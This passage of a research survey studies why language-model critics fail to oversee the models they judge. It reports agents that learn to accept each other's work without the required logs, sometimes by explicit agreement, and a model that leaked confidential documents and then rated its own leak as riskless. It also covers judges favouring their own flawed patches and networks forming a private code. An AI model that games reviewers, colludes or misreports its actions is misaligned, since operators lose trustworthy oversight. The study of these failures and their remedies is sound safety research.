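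Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After a correction for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The effect varied widely from judge to judge, so opposite biases may have cancelled out in the average.

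The studies also disagree about how bias changes with model size. Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found some of the largest biases in capable ones. The control for guessing explains part of this disagreement, because without it a weak judge can look biased when it is only guessing.

### Family bias and correlated errors

Critics in training often give pass-or-fail verdicts, so for them the question is how much of their own faulty work they pass. Pombal and colleagues measured this on tasks where a program can check every requirement. For each judge, they divided the false-pass rate on its own failures by its average false-pass rate on the failures of unrelated models:

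$$\text{ratio} = \frac{F_{\text{own}}}{F_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. Besides IFEval, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, which tests programs, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. HealthBench has no programmatic check, so they used the majority vote of five models in place of ground truth.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
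|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97 per cent accurate and a very low false-pass rate on other models' programs can produce a huge ratio. On IFEval, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. The researchers found similar patterns when they replaced the judge's own outputs with those of models from the same family, so using a critic from the same family doesn't reliably avoid the problem. A committee of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

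Some of these ratios may reflect correlated errors instead of preference. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it writes a program that solves the wrong problem, and it may misread the problem again when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for the difficulty of the task and the quality of the judge, but neither control removes the effect of a misreading that author and judge share.

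Even a modest correlation can make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose author and critic each get a share $e$ of problems wrong, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their errors. When the author is wrong, the critic is wrong too with probability

$$e + \varphi\,(1 - e).$$

If the author and critic each have an error rate of $e = 0.2$ and their errors are independent, the critic also gets 20 per cent of the author's wrongly answered questions wrong. If their errors have a correlation of $\varphi = 0.5$, this rises to 60 per cent. If the critic usually makes the same mistake as the author on these shared failures, it will pass most of the author's answers to them, even if it has no preference for its own work and doesn't recognise the author.

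Roytburg and colleagues use a control that can separate a judge's preference for its own work from its tendency to make the same error again. In one version, they replaced the judge's wrong answer only with the same wrong answer from another model. A judge that favours itself should accept its own answer more often, while one that only shares the error should accept both equally. The results were less precise than their main ones but consistent with them, which suggests that much of what earlier studies called self-preference was a judge's difficulty with the question.

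When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same dataset, each showed less preference for its own answers over the other's. Their answers may have become too similar for either to prefer its own. A developer who compared only those two models would think the judges had become fairer, but both might now favour answers in the style of the shared data over an outside model's.

### The same action in a different turn

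*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) varies how the conversation presents the work, which none of the earlier experiments does. It tests ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the user starts a new conversation with a message containing the action to be rated. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. The action can be the model's own, which the researchers call on-policy, or someone else's.

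One test used code patches for real software problems, with each project's test suite as ground truth. In the baseline, GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated working from broken ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

The drop in AUC is large in practical terms. If the ratings follow two normal curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a $d'$ of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. A threshold that passed 95 per cent of working patches would also pass about 5 per cent of broken ones in the baseline, 37 per cent in the previous-turn format and 46 per cent in the same-turn format. The judge has therefore become worse at telling working patches from broken ones, not just more lenient. The baseline AUC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a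 judge that reads patches without running them, so the drop may differ where the baseline is weaker.

In a security test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments with instructions to do something unsafe, such as using an insecure shell command. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Every patch contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a mistake, and the test can't show how the models would have treated safe patches.

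Some shifts were extreme. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated this action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when asked in a follow-up to its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving one model more room to reason before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model who had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the user's message named the model or another model as the author. Ratings shifted by a large amount only when the action appeared in the model's own turn.

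Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a second experiment, they labelled the same story selections either "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, regardless of who had made them. The label alone changed the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores when the selections were labelled as their own and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's. But when the experiment was repeated with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, the overall score changed by only 0.2 points, and the feasibility rating fell slightly. A 0.2-point effect would fall within the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. The two studies disagree mainly about whether the effect of stated authorship is large enough to worry about.

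Developers can easily miss self-attribution bias because they often test a critic on a fixed set of examples from people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were placed in Claude's own turn. A developer who tested a critic this way would expect 0.99 but might get 0.89 once the critic judged its own work. Those two figures come from different judges as well as different authors, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many pairs of judge and author, and the shifts in ratings were concentrated in pairs where both were the same model. There were exceptions, such as a set of computer-use scenarios that no tested model had written, where ratings still changed with the format.

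Moving the action to a new conversation avoids self-attribution bias, but it doesn't reduce correlated errors or a preference for the model's own style, because the text stays the same.

### How training could amplify the bias

None of these judges was rewarded for the author's success in the experiments, so the biases do not depend on a joint reward. A joint reward could still build on them, but only if a judge starts with some bias, the bias changes what the policy learns, and training in turn strengthens the bias.

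The starting bias is well supported for self-attribution. Self-preference exists in some models and on some tasks, but other models underrate their own work.

Overrating affects what the policy learns only if some answers are overrated more than others. Self-attribution bias raised the ratings of broken patches most, which shrinks the extra reward for better work and leaves the update more exposed to noise.

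The familiarity account would have a stronger effect, because the bonus would grow as the policy changed. Suppose a judge that shares the policy's weights adds $\lambda \log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the score of answer $y$, so that more predictable answers score higher. The policy's average bonus is then $-\lambda H$, where $H$ is its entropy, and it can raise its reward just by becoming more predictable. If each round of training finds the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the last one, then among equally good answers

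$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \lambda/\beta}.$$

With $\lambda/\beta = 0.5$, a policy that uses one of two equally good styles 60 per cent of the time would use it 65 per cent after one round, 71 after two and 80 after three. This calculation only illustrates how the loop could work, and it assumes that the familiarity account is right. The near-zero average that Chae and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that account, although their judges rated choices from a fixed list instead of text.

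Zhou's Qwen model learned to write convincing errors that also fooled outside judges, so self-preference alone can't explain why the errors passed. They may still have worked best on a judge from the same model family, since the false-pass rate rose most for the larger Qwen judge and least for Llama, but three judges are too few to establish that.

Training seems to strengthen a model's recognition of its own text. G. and Lindsey compared published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model. The base model was no more confident on its own text than on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more confident on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards widened it further. *From Implicit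 to Explicit* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ackerman and Panickssery that the chat version of Llama-3-8B recognised its own text while the base model did poorly.

It is still conjecture that models judge their own work more kindly when they recognize it better. The correlation that Panickssery and her co-authors reported supports this, but the re-run of their summary test found the opposite preference. The finding that self-attribution bias is strongest when the model did write the action is better support. Chen and colleagues measured a DBG score of 25.6 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.2 for the version with further training. That counts against the idea that further training automatically amplifies self-preference, though a base model often judges poorly, and guessing alone can inflate its score.

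The claim that a joint reward would favour a critic with a stronger self-preference is also conjecture. Unlike a self-score reward, an accuracy reward should weaken that preference. Always-yes collapse shows that general leniency can grow under a self-score reward, but it does not show that self-preference grows, because a judge that accepts everything does not favour its own work.

Researchers could test this by saving the critic at several points during training and giving each version faulty answers of matched quality, some written by the current policy and some by an unrelated model. Each answer would appear once in a user's message and once as the critic's own earlier reply. If the ratio of false-pass rates rose during training under a joint reward but stayed level under an accuracy reward, the joint reward would probably be the cause.

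## Tacit coordination between policy and critic

Most of the failures described so far came from one side, either a critic that approved too readily or a policy that learned to write convincing errors. When both can adapt, they may settle on behaviour that earns both more reward while the critic's verdicts become less informative. Researchers often call this collusion.

Collusion can be defined by two effects. The policy and critic both receive more reward than they would if the critic judged honestly, and the critic passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so its verdict is almost no evidence of whether an answer is right. In the earlier example, where 600 of 1,000 answers were right, a pass from the original critic raised the chance that an answer was right from 60 to 87 per cent. If the critic passed everything, that chance would stay at 60 per cent.

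Policy and critic can reach this state in several ways. Giving the critic a new partner helps to tell them apart.

| | How approval spreads | What a new partner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The two exchange messages and settle on approval | They have to agree again |
| Tacit coordination | Each adapts to the other's habits, without any agreement | The arrangement breaks down, because the habits no longer fit |
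| One-sided drift | The critic comes to approve more, whatever its partner does | Very little, because the critic approves the newcomer's work too |

Pricing software gives a clear case of tacit coordination. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes programs that learned to set prices by trial and error and kept them above the competitive level without communicating. They stopped keeping prices high when they faced a new rival, because each program had adapted to the one it had trained with.

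### The supervisor who sides with the worker

The classical account of a supervisor who protects the people he supervises comes from economics. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a model he published in 1986, describes a firm with three levels. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only the delivery. The engineer can always report fewer faults than he found.

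If the owner could see every payment in the firm, a fixed wage for the engineer would solve the problem. The engineer would gain nothing by lying, and the owner could base the worker's pay on the reports. This no longer works if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample contains four faulty pieces and that the worker loses 10 for each one the engineer reports. If the worker pays the engineer 20 to report none, each ends up 20 better off. The engineer would then report a clean sample every time, and Tirole concludes that the owner in this example would not hire an engineer.

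The hidden payment can also be non-monetary. Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their employees and passed on little reliable information about their shops. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce, and Tirole gives this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around.

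Tirole's engineer inspects the pieces and then misreports what he found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Critics can fail in either way, but a stricter standard helps only if the critic still examines the programs.

A trained critic needs no secret payment to collude with the policy, because a developer who rewards it for the policy's approved work has already built the transfer into its reward. A fixed reward, like a fixed wage, would not help, since a critic learns nothing from equal rewards. Tirole's other remedy carries over better. If the owner can observe an outcome that depends on the true quality of the pieces, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to push the worker harder. An outcome reward gives a critic the same reason to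 push the policy, with the weaknesses described earlier. Like Tirole's remedy, it requires a measurement that neither party can falsify.

### A private code between two networks

An early case of cooperative training gone wrong comes from work on explaining a model's predictions. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. A generator selects a few words from a text as a rationale, and a predictor has to work out the text's label, such as whether a beer review is favourable, from those words alone. The rationale is supposed to explain the prediction. The training data contain no examples of good rationales, so the generator learns only from the predictor's success and from limits on how many words it may select.

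*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two networks can satisfy this objective with a private code. The generator reads the whole review, so it can work out the label itself. It could then signal the label by selecting a full stop from every favourable review and a comma from every unfavourable one. The predictor would get every label right, but the rationales would explain nothing. The paper calls this degeneration.

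They tested for it by training a separate predictor on the words that the generator had left out. If the rationale contains the evidence, the remaining words should be nearly useless for predicting the label. The next table covers short reviews of a beer's appearance. The last two generators in it first guessed the label from the full text and then selected words to match that guess, which makes a private code easier to form.

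| How words were selected | Accuracy from selected words, per cent | Accuracy from remaining words, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| By the original generator | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| By a generator that guessed the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, trained against an adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A predictor that read the full text reached 87.1 per cent. The generator that guessed the label first therefore let its partner predict almost as accurately from about eight words, even though its selection left out more of the ordinary evidence than a random one did. This is hard to explain unless the generator and predictor shared a code.

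The evidence that the original generator colluded is weaker. On a related version of the task, it tended to select colour words. From a review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only the words for the dark-brown colour. Yu and colleagues suspect that it had divided the colours into favourable and unfavourable ones. But they infer this from examples, and some colours may in fact accompany better reviews.

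One remedy adds a third network, an adversary that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The generator loses reward when the adversary does well, so it has to put the real evidence in the rationale. On longer reviews, the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked rose from 68 to 86 per cent, while the predictor's accuracy fell by only about one point.

Both networks in these experiments were rewarded for matching the true labels, but they developed the code anyway. Their predictions stayed accurate, but the code made the explanations for them useless. Something similar could happen to a critic's written review. If a developer rewarded a policy and critic jointly for accurate verdicts, the policy might learn to leave one style of comment in programs it expected to work and another in programs it doubted. The critic could then judge those programs correctly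 without finding any faults in them, and its verdicts would fail on programs from anyone else.

Two networks can also get stuck without a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a predictor that overfits to whatever words the generator selects. Other words then look less useful than they are, so the generator keeps its poor selection. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), the most effective of several later remedies for degeneration is to have the generator and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, so that each restrains the other. The paper also cites an argument that some of these remedies are not guaranteed to work.

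### One model trained in both roles

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write programs and to compare them. As generator, it earns 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As verifier, it reads two of its own programs for the same problem and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to a value $s_i$ between 0 and 1. With $T_i$ for the test result, the verifier's reward for programs A and B is

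$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|s_i - T_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |s_i - T_i|\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise, so a correct program earns any reward only if it scores at least 0.8, and an incorrect one only if it scores at most 0.2.

Singh and colleagues added this threshold to prevent what they call the safe-bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a score of about 0.5. Without the threshold, that score earns 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. A verifier that is 60 per cent sure a program is right would average 0.6 by scoring it 1, but that advantage of 0.1 is small enough that noise can hide it. With the threshold, the middle score earns nothing, so the advantage grows to 0.6.

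They also describe an empty-solution loop, in which the generator starts to produce empty or plainly faulty programs and the verifier earns full reward by correctly scoring them near 0. These verdicts are accurate but useless for choosing a program, because every program is bad. The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the generator writes nothing that works, the verifier has nothing to learn from and earns no reward.

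Singh and colleagues write that generator and verifier "collude" in such cases, but neither collapse quite fits the definition by effects. The safe bet brings the generator no reward, so it is one-sided drift, this time towards indecision. In the empty-solution loop, the generator still gets a reward of 0 for an empty program. Gradient coupling may be the cause, since training the verifier also changes the weights the generator uses to write programs. Once all the programs for a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the generator's training no longer corrects the decline. The paper's main text gives no measurements of either collapse, so it is hard to say how quickly or how often they happen.

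The pairing rule has the side effect of slightly favouring approval. At least half of the programs the verifier sees in training are right, so giving every program the top score earns at least half of the full reward, while giving every program the bottom score earns at most half. This bias probably matters less here than it would for pass-or-fail verdicts, because the system chooses between programs, and scores that are too high for both leave their order unchanged.

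With both rules in place, co-training helped. Singh and colleagues sampled 16 programs per problem and let the model choose one through pairwise comparisons. On LiveCodeBench-v5, the chosen program was right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 per cent for a model trained in the same way to score one program at a time. The co-trained model's first attempts also beat those of a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. The comparison was fair in computing effort, since the co-trained model wrote four programs and four verdicts per problem, while the other model wrote eight programs.

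Part of the benefit came from judging the policy's current work. The verifier did worse on all the benchmarks when it trained on programs the starting model had written in advance. A developer who keeps policy and critic apart to prevent collusion may therefore give up some performance.

### Two agents that check each other

Approval without checking can also spread between models that aren't being trained, if they remember earlier rounds. Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) with a game that *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses in its experiments. Two agents, Alice and Bob, run on the same model and play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. Each agent is therefore a policy for its own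 task and a critic for the other's.

The rule allows an agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log of that work. The log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The agents can exchange five rounds of messages, each limited to 200 characters, so the log never fits and the rule always requires rejection. But both agents earn 10 points for every verdict that matches the truth, and the work is usually right. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private reflection that it can read in later episodes.

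At first the agents followed the rule and rejected, but received feedback that they were wrong. By the fourth episode of one game, an agent had written in its reflection, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted and received feedback that it was right. The other agent had learned the same lesson, and from then on both accepted everything.

Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive when both agents accept without the log. Across ten models, 93.6 per cent of games included at least one such episode. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for testing, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82 per cent of episodes, so general ability did little to prevent collusion.

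The reflections usually changed before the verdicts did. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that was still rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent otherwise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. The reflections may matter more for starting collusion than for sustaining it. After the reward had stopped, Cahyono deleted them from the memories of pairs that already colluded, and both agents still accepted in 66 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the model.

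The habit made the verdicts almost useless as a guide to quality. Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, and calculating from their percentages, the agents accepted 124 of 174 right answers (71 per cent) and 21 of 26 wrong ones (81 per cent). Rejecting every answer would have revealed no more about quality. But under the rule, an acceptance also assures the operator that the reviewer received the full log, and an agent that accepts without the log removes that assurance.

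### Why approval pays

The game rewards only accuracy, with no bonus for kindness to the other agent. An agent without the log still does better by accepting, because most of the other agent's work is right. Luo and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if the work has a chance $p$ of being right, such an agent can expect $10p$ points from accepting and $10(1-p)$ from rejecting, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. At the observed 87 per cent, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. For the same reason, the critic with an accuracy reward passed every program that was 70 per cent likely to be right.

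A designer might try to fix this with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Proposition 2 shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose that a correct verdict earns +1, a wrong rejection −1, and a wrong acceptance $-(1+\lambda)$. Accepting then earns $p - (1-p)(1+\lambda)$ on average and rejecting earns $1-2p$, so accepting still pays more if

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must exceed about 11 if the agents are right 87 per cent of the time ($p = 0.87$), 36 if they are right 95 per cent of the time, and 196 if they are right 99 per cent of the time. More accurate agents therefore need a larger penalty, and the designer has to know how accurate they are to set it. A very large penalty also makes training noisier, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

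The propositions explain why agents start to accept, but not why they continue after the incentive is gone. Cahyono studied this in a shorter version of the game, with 15 pairs for each of three models. He saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then continued from that point under different conditions.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
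|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Each acceptance without the log cost 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| The reward stopped and both memories were blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures give the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted. A penalty of 10 points makes rejection the better choice at any $p$ below 1, because an acceptance can never earn more than 10. Most pairs kept accepting, although four episodes may have been too few for them to interpret the unexplained penalty. In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted, so the reward started the habit and the agents' memory of earlier episodes kept it going. Cahyono continued only with pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the figures may overstate how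 persistent the habit is in general.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues kept the game and its feedback unchanged but trained the agents' model with a different reward. The new reward depends on whether the full log has arrived, which a program checks by comparing the log with the messages the agent received.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
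| Full log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Full log not received | −1 | 0 |

Proposition 3 has two parts. First, without the log, rejecting earns more than accepting at every value of $p$, so no penalty needs adjusting. Second, a correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, which gives agents a reason to obtain the log when they can. This incentive holds as long as an agent that reads the log judges correctly more than half the time.

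The method, PROVE, rewards each call to the model for what it affects. A message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, since it may carry evidence or a request for it, and a reflection earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls that solve an agent's own task earn +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Luo and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, some with room to send the whole log. They then tested the model on ten-episode games with new tasks.

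| Measure, in per cent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Acceptances once the full log had arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The first two rows cover games in which the log could not fit, and the third covers both kinds of game. The last row covers games in which the log could be sent, and it shows that the model had not simply learned to reject. The effect also lasted beyond the six episodes of the training games, and rewording the rule or halving or doubling the message limit did not remove it.

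Rewarding the task-solving calls proved necessary because one set of weights does both jobs. After four of the twelve training updates, a version without that reward solved 80.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent for the full method and 85.8 per cent for the untrained model. It also colluded in 25.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.3 per cent for the full method.

The trained agents faced the same pressure, since they were still usually told they were wrong after a rejection. They received this message 164 times, compared with 50 for the untrained agents, because they rejected more often. In 78 per cent of cases, the untrained agents responded with a reflection that relaxed the rule, and 72 per cent of those reflections led to an acceptance in the next episode. After training, these figures fell to 32 and 9 per cent.

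The model learned to ask for evidence more than it learned to find faults. In games where the log could be sent, untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 wrong answers and trained agents accepted 15 of 28, as calculated from the published percentages. Trained agents still accepted an answer without a verified log in 33.0 per cent of verdicts in those games, down from 47.5 per cent before training, though in many of these cases most or all of the log had arrived in a form that the strict check did not recognise. The method also works only where a program can confirm that the evidence has arrived, and judging whether the evidence is good enough would require another critic.

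### Whether to call it collusion

Researchers who study these failures often use the word "collusion" without assuming intent. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) uses the verb "collude" for small networks that could exchange commas and full stops, and economists use it for pricing programs that have never communicated. This usage is practical because the verdicts mislead an operator who relies on them just as much whether or not the models planned it, and intent would be hard to establish from a model's behaviour.

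The objection is that the word suggests two parties acting together. In the verification game, an agent is rewarded for accepting regardless of what the other agent does. When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one, the untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0 per cent of its verdicts, almost as often as with an untrained partner, although the trained agent rarely did the same. After the reward had stopped, Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a copy that had no memory. The copies never accepted, but the agents that kept their memories still did so in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of their verdicts, depending on the model. Judging by how agents behave with a new partner, this looks mostly like each agent drifting on its own.

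There was also some real coordination. In nine of Cahyono's 45 pairs, acceptance began with an explicit agreement. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Two of the three models also accepted less often when paired with a newcomer than with their former partner. Copies of a capable model might one day deliberately pass one another's faulty work because they share an aim, but none of these experiments tests this hypothesis.

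Cahyono instead regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow. He thinks the real problem is that the habit continues after the reward has stopped. That seems fair to the agents, but even the first accepted summary misleads an operator who believes that someone has read the logs.

The choice of word can also affect the remedy. Someone who suspects a conspiracy would break up the pair, but this worked poorly while the reward continued. In 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, the remaining agent and a newcomer again both accepted in at least two of their first five episodes, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Cahyono had more success when he removed the message limit, which let the full log through, and planted faulty work for the colluding agents to review. They accepted it in only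 2 of 135 cases, so they could still recognise bad work but had lacked the evidence to do so.

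## Separating the critic's reward from the policy's success

Reward separation means computing the critic's reward so that it does not rise when the policy succeeds or wins approval. A critic that wrongly passes the meeting-room program then gains nothing from that verdict, even if the policy does. Separation concerns only how the developer calculates the reward, so one model can play both roles and still have separate rewards, as with the gold labels in Soft-SVeRL. Two models can also share a reward.

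Training the critic on separate data changes its knowledge but leaves its incentive to approve faulty work intact. Freezing the critic keeps its standard constant, but the policy can still exploit it. Developers can also hide the outcome from the critic. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) instructs one judge to assess an agent's behaviour without guessing whether the run succeeded. This guards against hindsight if the judge follows the instruction, but it doesn't change any rewards.

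### What accurate judgment earns

A critic's reward can be more or less separate from the policy's success. One test of this is how much more the critic would earn by judging every answer correctly than by passing every answer. The next table gives this difference for a policy that gets 60 or 90 per cent of its answers right. For the outcome reward, it assumes that the policy revises only after a fail and repairs 15 per cent of its wrong answers, as in the earlier figures for weak critiquing.

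| Critic's reward | 60 per cent right | 90 per cent right |
|---|---|---|
| Its own approval | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| The policy's success after revision | +0.06 | +0.015 |
| Right verdicts | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Right verdicts, with right and wrong answers weighted equally | +0.50 | +0.50 |

A critic rewarded for its own approval gets less reward when it judges well. Under the outcome reward, good judgment raises the critic's reward only slightly, because most repairs fail. The gain is much larger under the accuracy reward, but it shrinks as the policy improves. A critic that passes everything gets an accuracy reward of 0.6 when the policy is right 60% of the time, and 0.9 when it is right 90% of the time. Its total reward therefore still rises with the policy's success, even though it gets nothing for passing incorrect work.

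Giving correct and incorrect answers equal total weight stops the critic's reward from depending on the policy's success rate, because a critic that gives every answer the same verdict then always earns 0.5. A developer can do this by reweighting the policy's answers, or by planting errors to fix the mix in advance.

### A game of care and checking

A game with invented numbers shows what separate rewards do when both models adapt. For each task, the policy works either carefully or carelessly. Careful work is always right but deducts 0.3 from the policy's reward, while careless work is always faulty and has no deduction. The policy gets 1 each time the critic passes its work. The critic either passes the work unread or checks it, which always reveals a fault if there is one but deducts 0.1 from the critic's reward. Each model maximises its own average reward, and the policy cannot tell which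 work the critic will check. For a language model, the deductions might come from a penalty on long outputs.

Suppose first that the critic gets a reward of 1 for each pass. Checking then lowers its reward by 0.1 and gains it nothing, so the critic never checks. The policy earns 1 by being careless and 0.7 by being careful, so it stops taking care, and the critic passes all of its work even though all of it is faulty.

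Now suppose that the critic gets 1 for each right verdict instead. If it always checked, the policy would always take care, and the checks would be wasted. If it never checked, the policy would always be careless, and checking would pay. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each model choosing at random in proportions that leave the other indifferent. Let $s$ be the share of careless work and $c$ the share that the critic checks. Passing work unread earns the critic $1-s$ and checking earns $1-0.1$, while carelessness earns the policy $1-c$ and care earns $1-0.3$. Setting each pair equal gives

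$$s = 0.1, \qquad c = 0.3, \qquad s\,(1-c) = 0.07.$$

The critic checks 30 per cent of the work and 10 per cent of the work is careless, so 7 per cent of all work is faulty and passes. That is a large improvement on 100 per cent, but the critic still passes 70 per cent of the faulty work. Its verdicts are right 93 per cent of the time, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

The effort a check requires of the critic determines how often the policy is careless, and the effort care requires of the policy determines how often the critic checks. Penalising the policy for faults can therefore let more faulty work pass. If a failed answer earned the policy −1 instead of 0, checking 15 per cent of the work would be enough to deter carelessness, so the critic would check half as often. The policy would still be careless 10 per cent of the time, and the share of all work that is faulty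 and passes would rise from 7 to 8.5 per cent. Doubling the critic's reward for a right verdict works better, because it halves both the share of careless work, to 5 per cent, and the share that is faulty and passes, to 3.5 per cent.

Planted errors can eliminate the problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of the items contain a planted error and that the critic cannot tell these items from ordinary work. Passing everything unread now earns at most 0.8, while checking earns 0.9. Checking is better whatever the policy does, so the critic always checks and the policy always takes care. The same holds for any share of planted errors above 10 per cent and below 90 per cent, the level at which failing everything unread would earn as much as checking.

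Planting fewer errors still helps. The critic is indifferent when planted and real faults together make up 10 per cent of the items, so each planted error replaces a real one. If 5 per cent of the items have planted errors, the share of all items that pass with the policy's own faults falls from 7 to 3.5 per cent.

Training might cycle around the mixed equilibrium instead of settling there, because each update to one model changes what is best for the other. The assumption that a check reveals every fault matters even more.

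### Bugs planted by people

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used planted errors to train a critic called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

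The contractor who had planted a bug then ranked three model-written critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trained on its scores. CriticGPT therefore earned reward for critiques that people who knew of a bug would rate highly, not for ChatGPT's success. The known bug affected the reward only through human judgment, which had its own biases. For example, contractors usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did.

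Having a reference bug made the ranking easier, and contractors agreed with one another more often. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests. On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training to match it, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

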